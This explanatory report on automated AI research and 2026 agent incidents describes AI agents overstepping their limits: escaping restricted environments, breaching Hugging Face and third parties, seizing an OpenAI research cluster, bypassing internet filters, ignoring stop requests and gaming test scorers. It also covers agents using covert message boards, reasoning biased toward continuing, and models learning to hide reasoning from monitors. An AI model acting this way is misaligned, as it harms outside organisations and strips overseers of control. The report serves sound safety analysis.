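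Surveys can also make a model look less capable than it is. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because it could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, since the model had already reached the top of most relevant tests. METR (2026) judged the survey weak evidence, citing its size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed it. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it.

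### Has progress doubled?

Because experiments still need computing power, a fourfold gain in staff productivity speeds up model improvement by less than fourfold. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about fortyfold, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes that estimate but disputes it, and guesses about fivefold instead.

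The gap reflects different assumptions about how much labour matters compared with computing power. In a simple model, the rate of progress equals labour productivity raised to a power *s*, with everything else fixed. If doubling the rate of progress takes a fortyfold uplift in labour productivity, *s* is about 0.19, and if it takes a fivefold uplift, *s* is about 0.43. If *s* is one-third, the weight from the salary estimate, doubling would take an eightfold uplift, and a fourfold uplift would speed progress up by a factor of about 1.6. Nobody outside the companies has the data to choose between these values, and the right value may change as AI takes over more of the work.

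METR has since measured the speed of progress itself. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing staff and examining training data, computing power and the results of unreleased models. The Argentine newspaper Diario Popular reports the main findings in *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 to allow for other sources of error. It concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share.

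This is better evidence than a staff survey because it concerns the models the research produced. It also suggests that Anthropic's fortyfold estimate is too high. In informal polls on the company's internal messaging system in October, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, far below forty, yet progress had nearly doubled.

Three limitations weaken the finding somewhat. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest. The comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been one of unusually slow progress. Anthropic could censor confidential material, so METR had to leave out most of the evidence it considered most useful and ask readers to trust its judgement more than usual.

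Anthropic could be progressing at a steady rate twice as fast as before, so the doubling does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining either. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used Claude mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions might soon matter more.

### What if AI did all the research?

The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues applies to present conditions. Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, ask what would happen once AI did all AI research. More efficient software would then directly enlarge the research workforce, because if an AI researcher took half as much computing power to run, the same chips could run twice as many.

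Chan and colleagues derive their figure of millions of AI researchers from tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In tests of research tasks lasting up to eight hours, models produced about 500,000 tokens. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million after allowing for a tenfold error either way. The calculation assumes that OpenAI would use all this capacity for research.

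Whether such a workforce keeps speeding itself up depends on *r*, the return to research discussed above. The other two terms drop out because Chan and colleagues assume that research labour grows in proportion to software quality. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Their values for *r* come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9.

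In the projected explosion, which uses the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Training efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months from software improvements alone, so the doublings after that take about 3.4 months, then 2.6, and so on. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

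This arithmetic assumes that *r* stays constant through all nine doublings, and the evidence that it starts above 1 is not strong. The 90 per cent credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress fades. The historical estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew rapidly over the same period and some of the software improvement may have depended on it. Chan and colleagues also give reasons why *r* could be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and a more capable AI researcher might have ideas that no number of mediocre ones would reach.

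The two papers give different values for *r*. Chan and colleagues count only increases in labour, which they say should give a lower value than counting all inputs together, but their estimates are higher than the value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use for all inputs. Differences in subfield and method may explain the gap, which matters because the threshold for today's loop depends on *r*.

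| Return to research (*r*) | Basis | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Calibration by Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 1.2 | Lowest central estimate in Chan and colleagues | 13% |
| 1.4 | Average of the three subfields | 11% |
| 1.9 | Highest central estimate | 8% |
| 2.1 | Efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% |

The last row uses one of the higher estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite and keeps their figure for the growth of research effort. The 9 per cent implied by Anthropic's fourfold claim would meet the condition in the bottom two rows. A twofold uplift, which gives about 4 per cent a point, would not meet it in any row. The conclusion that the loop is still too weak is therefore much better supported if staff exaggerate their gains than if they don't.

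### Limits from computing power and data

Chan and colleagues discuss limits on computing power and data but leave both out of their projection. Computing power seems the more serious limit to software progress in the near term. By one estimate, experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used 10 per cent. Millions of AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

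The strength of the feedback loop depends mainly on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, a software-only explosion is not possible on the limited data available, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. More efficient algorithms would not remove this obstacle by themselves, since they reduce the computing needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. If researchers can instead extrapolate from small experiments, as they already do in some cases, the same chips can support far more research. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive.

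A related worry is that some algorithmic improvements may work only with a lot of computing power. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that efficiency in the initial stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it further has no effect. AI researchers could then keep finding better algorithms that no one had the chips to use. But they may have found mostly large-scale improvements because companies were building ever larger models and wanted algorithms that suited them. If computing power were fixed, researchers might look for improvements that don't need more of it, and find them.

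Training time could also slow progress. A large training run can take three months, and by the third doubling of the projected explosion, software quality would be doubling faster than that. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could repeatedly improve the same model instead of starting again, or use more efficient methods to shorten the runs, but they don't know how much either would help.

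The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress past 2028. But models can learn from their own attempts instead where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics, coding and much AI research. A shortage of data may therefore slow the growth of broad capabilities more than it slows the feedback loop.

More money could loosen several of these limits by paying for chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a second loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely, so the result is best read as a sign that the two loops together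 could overcome diminishing returns. Companies also have to turn the money into working datacentres, and local opposition led them to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

### Forecasts

The available forecasts concern different events. In August 2025 METR published a pilot study that asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, how likely it was that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Cunningham and colleagues report that the experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent and the superforecasters 8 per cent.

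In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more, meaning an AI system could plausibly build its own successor. He said he had reached this view reluctantly, from public information. Lermen advises reading commercial laboratories' public statements with their context in mind, which seems fair because claims that a company is close to automating its research appeal to investors.

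These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because automation could arrive without tripling the growth of effective compute if chips or diminishing returns held progress back. For example, someone who gave automation a 60 per cent chance, and a tripling a one-in-three chance if automation happened, would give both together a 20 per cent chance, the same as METR's experts.

The 2025 forecasts now look somewhat low. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration about a year after the pilot study and more than two years before the deadline, though its estimate covers only one company and measures benchmark scores, not effective compute. Chan and colleagues mention a tentative extrapolation that also suggests the forecasts are low. The length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and if that continued, AI could do research projects lasting several months by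 mid-2028. However, much of the evidence for the trend comes from well-defined tasks, whereas the goal of a months-long research project usually changes along the way.

AI researchers broadly agree on where the automation of their work is heading, but not on how fast. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of the research by itself, and finally runs whole research cycles. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth.

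We can't infer from this sample how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of them found through personal networks or through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so people who already took the idea seriously were more likely to be included. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government. Their reasons are more useful than these totals. Those who expected secrecy cited the advantage over competitors and the shortage of computing power, since chips used to serve customers can't also be used for research. Those who expected release mostly cited money, because a company that needs to raise billions of dollars every year has to show investors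 a growing business, which is hard to do with a model it doesn't sell.

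## Could the first serious harm come from AI companies' own software and datacentres?

The first serious harm has already come from AI companies' own software and datacentres. During 2026, AI agents in tests and training runs broke into several companies' systems, copied private data and took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, although nobody had asked them to attack anything real. The reported damage was far below even California's relatively low threshold for a catastrophe. Several further steps would be needed for a catastrophe to begin this way, and the evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

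### Why new capabilities arrive here first

A company's own staff use its newest models first, and some of those models never go on sale, including the one responsible for most of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes that model in its technical report on the attack as a research prototype comparable in scale to the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, with only a small number of internal users. Developers also test a model's hacking skills before release, without the filters that customers' versions have, so that they can measure everything it can do. A model therefore makes its first serious use of a new hacking skill inside the company, where it has the fewest restraints.

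Results in AI companies' own software and datacentres are quick to check, with almost no physical delay. Agents there already have much of what an outside attacker would have to steal, because they need code, computing power and login credentials for their ordinary work. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one set of credentials for the internal service that supplied software packages. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional access controls and monitoring by April 2026.

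Customers got the strongest protections. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on the kind of test that led to the breach, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. The original test ran without these protections.

### AI in datacentre engineering

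Companies give agents this access because the work is valuable. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. One of the resulting programs assigns jobs to machines in Google's datacentres and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. The system also sped up a routine used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which shortened their training by 1 per cent. In chip design, it found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit, though the ordinary design software independently found the same improvement.

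The difference between 23 per cent and 1 per cent is another case of Amdahl's law. A routine that runs 23 per cent faster finishes in about 81 per cent of the time. If that saves only 1 per cent of the training run, the routine took up about 5 per cent of it, and even an instant version would save no more than that. Such gains are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it would take many of them to change the pace of AI research.

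AlphaEvolve produces a program that engineers can inspect before they use it. Newer agents carry out more of the project themselves, which gives them more chances to go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work unaided for very long periods. OpenAI tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a better way to shrink the adjustments made late in training. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit publicly, and spent an hour getting out of its restricted environment to do so.

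OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cited it, and together they brought the number of steps down from 3,030 to 2,890. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The harm was slight, since only a research result got out. But of all the 2026 incidents, this one came most directly from research automation, because the model was doing AI research well and published a finding that a competitor's model then built on.

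### The breach of Hugging Face

The July breach originated in training two months earlier. OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring program rewards its successes. A few tasks were impossible by accident, because they required files the agents could not reach. On 12 May an agent left a note on the shared software service, asking if any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May they were also using the service to reach the internet.

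OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at the time. One team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to the agents' activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service, and the security team repaired it without understanding what the message board was for. The tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

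A new message board appeared the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also staged the attack through an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and through a user's account on another platform.

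The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. The test, called ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce these strings. But they had also read a paper about the test and expected the scoring program to check whether they had used the intended method, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the strings would have been enough.

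Faulty tasks explain much of the persistence. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR says many of them could not be solved in the intended way.

METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They also did not examine what the agents under investigation did to OpenAI itself, so the only account of that comes from the company. On 19 July, those agents gained administrator control of a cluster of machines in OpenAI's research environment. The resulting alert finally led staff to the agents, and the next day staff connected the activity to the breach that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

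By then, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was behind it. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data. It rebuilt the cluster, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

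### Other incidents in 2026

The breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. In these exercises, a tester hides information on a fictional company's machine and asks the model to break in and find it. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises.

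Claude Opus 4.7 caused the worst damage. In four runs it attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Mythos 5 used to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after it identified the company as real. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the attacks.

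In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems. Anthropic's first search had missed this case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

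On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, as Press Trust of India (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped the run.

There have probably been more cases than these. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count depends on what companies look for and choose to disclose.

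The incidents differ in how closely they were tied to the automation of AI research and in how much ordinary mistakes contributed.

| Incident | Tie to research automation | Mistakes in the set-up |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT contest | Direct: the model was improving a training method | Conflicting instructions, a flaw in the restricted environment |
| Hugging Face breach | Partial: the model was a research prototype and the behaviour grew in training, but the task was a hacking test | Impossible tasks, monitoring switched off, alerts not followed up |
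| Anthropic's four cases | Weak: hacking tests of new models | Internet left open, no stated limits on targets |
| UK AISI test | Weak: a hacking test outside the companies | Deliberate internet access without rules for its use |
| 20 September | Partial: it happened while a model was in training | A filter that did not hold |

Most of the harm in 2026 came from testing what new models could do, rather than from using them to build better ones. But the two activities share staff, machines and models, and a company that develops models faster has to test them more often.

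### The pauses

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, and resumed them after adding controls. It also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block escape attempts. Some of that training was still paused at the end of August.

OpenAI first halted any work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI acted partly because of the breach and partly because early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical level of hacking skill.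 After the September incident, it announced a broader pause on all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

Unlike a hospital hit by a cyberattack, an AI company whose own agents escape its control can pause the research that made the harm possible, and it has a strong reason to. The pauses in 2026 had little effect on the research loop. A two-week pause is about a tenth of the time training efficiency currently takes to double, and in August OpenAI stopped only one kind of training. Monitoring may have a larger and more lasting effect, because OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

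### Were these just configuration errors?

Sceptics think that people set the tests up badly and the models did roughly what the testers had asked. Anthropic took this view in July, when it called its three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats the OpenAI breach as a containment failure that long-established security practice could have prevented. Willison pointed out that UK AISI had given its agents internet access and removed the developers' filters, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' products, although UK AISI, which does not sell the models, found and published the incidents.

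Much of this is right. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents in the British test what they were allowed to do on the internet. If OpenAI's own monitoring system had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

But Anthropic has since withdrawn its July interpretation, for persuasive reasons. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original transcript and edited its input to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, given individual results from the same run without the preceding history, were much more likely to identify a system as real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue.

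Opus 4.7 failed differently. It identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise without checking. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented most of the harm in that case.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All three had the same configuration, so it cannot explain the difference. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows what they would do to a real target. Likewise, every run in the British test had internet access and no filters, which gave agents the opportunity to attack, but 112 of the 122 runs produced no unsanctioned action.

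The configuration argument applies least well to OpenAI. Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that the company had tested, through previously unknown flaws. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who studied the attack and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is evidence about the agent's motive more than about the danger, since the agents broke into the servers anyway. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and a few refused to take part for that reason.

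Errors in training can make a model behave badly, so configuration errors and badly behaved models need not be rival explanations. By spring 2026 Anthropic was making practice environments for reinforcement learning faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults including broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat.

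To see what such faults do, its researchers trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was rewarded. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Before that training, the same model did not behave nearly as badly. The 80 environments were hand-picked and exposed the model to such faults more heavily than any normal training run would, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not how much it contributed to the July incidents. Anthropic thinks the mechanism was one of several causes.

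The research loop matters most here because, if AI speeds up writing practice environments more than vetting them, each new model will learn from a larger share of environments that nobody has properly checked.

### What would turn this into a catastrophe?

The agents in these incidents caused limited damage partly because their only goal was a passing score. A catastrophe would require something to make the behaviour more lasting, more widespread or harder to stop, and there are three obvious candidates.

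The best-supported possibility is that **flaws pass to later models**. During a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found rising rates of complex cheating and of unauthorised messages between agents. Training rewarded the cheating, which may have made the later model more likely to use similar methods. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been in training while the first board existed.

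Behaviour can also spread without any training. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found material left by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. In the British test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. Deleting a flawed model may therefore not remove everything it left behind.

Flaws aren't inevitably inherited, though. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to game its rewards, and reverted to a version from three days earlier. The biased reasoning it found in Mythos 5 has generally declined across its released models. An undetected flaw would worry us more, and the record on detection is poor. Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release tests indicated misbehaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5. Anthropic's audit also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the models' written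 reasoning, which could teach a model to hide the thoughts that monitors depend on.

A stolen model would run without the developer's filters, and the developer couldn't shut it down. In April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work because it judged that its Mythos models had become a target for well-resourced attackers. It now also prepares for the possibility that its own models will break out of its systems. The evidence that either will happen soon is weaker. Anthropic found no case in which Claude copied itself out, and the agents at OpenAI collected credentials, code and datasets, which they used to pursue their test. But those agents did gain administrator control of a research cluster, so an agent trying to steal a model might have made some progress.

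**Agents could run unsupervised on large computing resources.** The July agents ran unsupervised for eleven days, from the first message on the new board to the alert that exposed them, which is a long time in computer security. They divided up the work and pooled computing power from test runs that were supposed to be separate.

The agents were also disorganised, getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to stop. They depended on OpenAI's own tests for most of their computing power, so activity fell sharply when many runs ended on 12 July. There were only 1,200 agents, equal to 0.006 per cent of the 20 million AI researchers in the estimate by Chan and colleagues. No incident in 2026 came close to agents controlling a large share of a company's machines for weeks.

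Whether the first serious harm could come from AI companies' own systems depends mostly on monitoring. OpenAI now expects staff to halt an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-level alert is false. That rule would have ended the July attack early if the alert had gone off. Anthropic tested its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, on its own incidents. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this behaviour reliably.

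## Would cyberattacks come first?

Nobody ordered the cyberattack on Hugging Face, but spies and criminals also use AI to carry out attacks deliberately. In late 2026, such attacks disrupted public services in several countries. If the first catastrophe is intentional and financial damage counts, it will probably be a cyberattack. The case for a cyberattack is much weaker if only deaths count and the threshold is a million.

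Most of the five factors suggest that cyberattacks could cause catastrophic harm early. An attacker usually knows within seconds whether an attempt has worked. Attacks involve almost no physical delay because the targets are already online. Anyone who can run one copy of a capable model can run a hundred for a hundred times the price, without recruiting or training anybody. Defenders may take months to repair a flaw they know about. The size of the worst case is the doubtful factor, since most intrusions do modest damage and most intruders want only money or secrets.

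### Why skill at programming carries over to hacking

A security flaw is often a programming mistake that lets outsiders read, change or control something they shouldn't. To find one, a person reads unfamiliar code, guesses how it will behave when given unusual input, runs it, and revises the guess. An engineer debugs training code in much the same way. AI companies want models that debug well because nearly every research project needs debugging, so the feedback loop improves hacking skill even if nobody aims for that. Debugging and finding security flaws also both give quick, automatic feedback, the kind models learn from fastest.

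The measured trends fit this account. The UK AI Security Institute's blog post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. The institute uses METR's data to derive a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks. This similarity doesn't prove that one skill produces the other, since larger training runs would improve both.

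The carry-over also seems uneven. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises in Anthropic's three July cases, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success at finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85 to 100 per cent, while success at evasion rose only from 51 to 52 per cent. Going unnoticed depends partly on guessing what a defender will look for, and fixing training code gives a model little practice at that.

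### How AISI measures hacking skill

AISI bases its trend on a set of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting flaws. It timed human experts on more than a third of the exercises and used experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model completes successfully 80 per cent of the time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old models with new ones.

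In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends. The size of the jump is easiest to see from an earlier model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, which is 23 months at the faster rate and 39 at the slower one. Only about half a year after Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. (Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacker of its day, so the comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat.)

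AISI does not know whether these two models began a faster trend or were a one-off. Six tasks is a very small sample, and AISI has timed few people on them. Without the token limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The 4.7-month figure is more robust, since leaving out any single model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The testing also has gaps because AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people, as *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. AISI could resume most of its work only around the start of October.

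A real attack strings many such tasks together, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends, and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

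A second range, Cooling Tower, concentrates on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. A third, Zero Energy, has much better security.

| Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (average of 16 steps) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
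| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts each, the rise from three completions to six between versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. The jump on Zero Energy, from completing no attempts to completing all of them, is too large to be luck.

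### The hardened network

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted weak path for models to find. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review its security. AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

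The models' only goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and they had no guidance on how to do it. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

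At the median price, $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 runs. If only one in twenty worked against real companies, an attacker would still get into about 30 of them.

Even a one-in-twenty success rate might not carry over to a real attack, because several features made the test easier. No person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding, although the machines had automated protection. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the machines' security updates dated from before September. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. The next version of the range will test separately whether a model can get in and what it can do once inside.

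Other features of the test probably held the models back. No human expert steered them, and AISI thinks better supporting software or a bigger budget could have improved the results. It therefore wants people to read its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). That is a fair description of the models' skill, but they could do worse against real organisations than in the test, which had no defenders.

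OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI said its results supported that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. The second way closely resembles the Zero Energy test.

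Irregular was more cautious. It judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. The two evaluators may have defined "hardened" differently, and AISI's models had the unintended head start. The safest conclusion is that AI can now take over a small, fairly well-protected network if it starts with a connection to internal systems and nobody intervenes. Many organisations are probably less secure than that.

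### What people still had to do

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude, and approved the important steps, including which data to take. They also had to check Claude's claims, because it sometimes reported login details that did not work.

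A few months later, Bloomberg reported, citing the security company Gambit Security, that an unidentified hacker had used Claude to break into several Mexican government agencies and take about 150 gigabytes of data. In this case, the hacker had to keep pressing Claude after it refused to help, and also asked ChatGPT for more information.

People made the important decisions in both attacks, so neither seems to fall under California's cyberattack clause, regardless of the damage. The clause is more likely to cover future attacks if attackers leave more of those decisions to AI.

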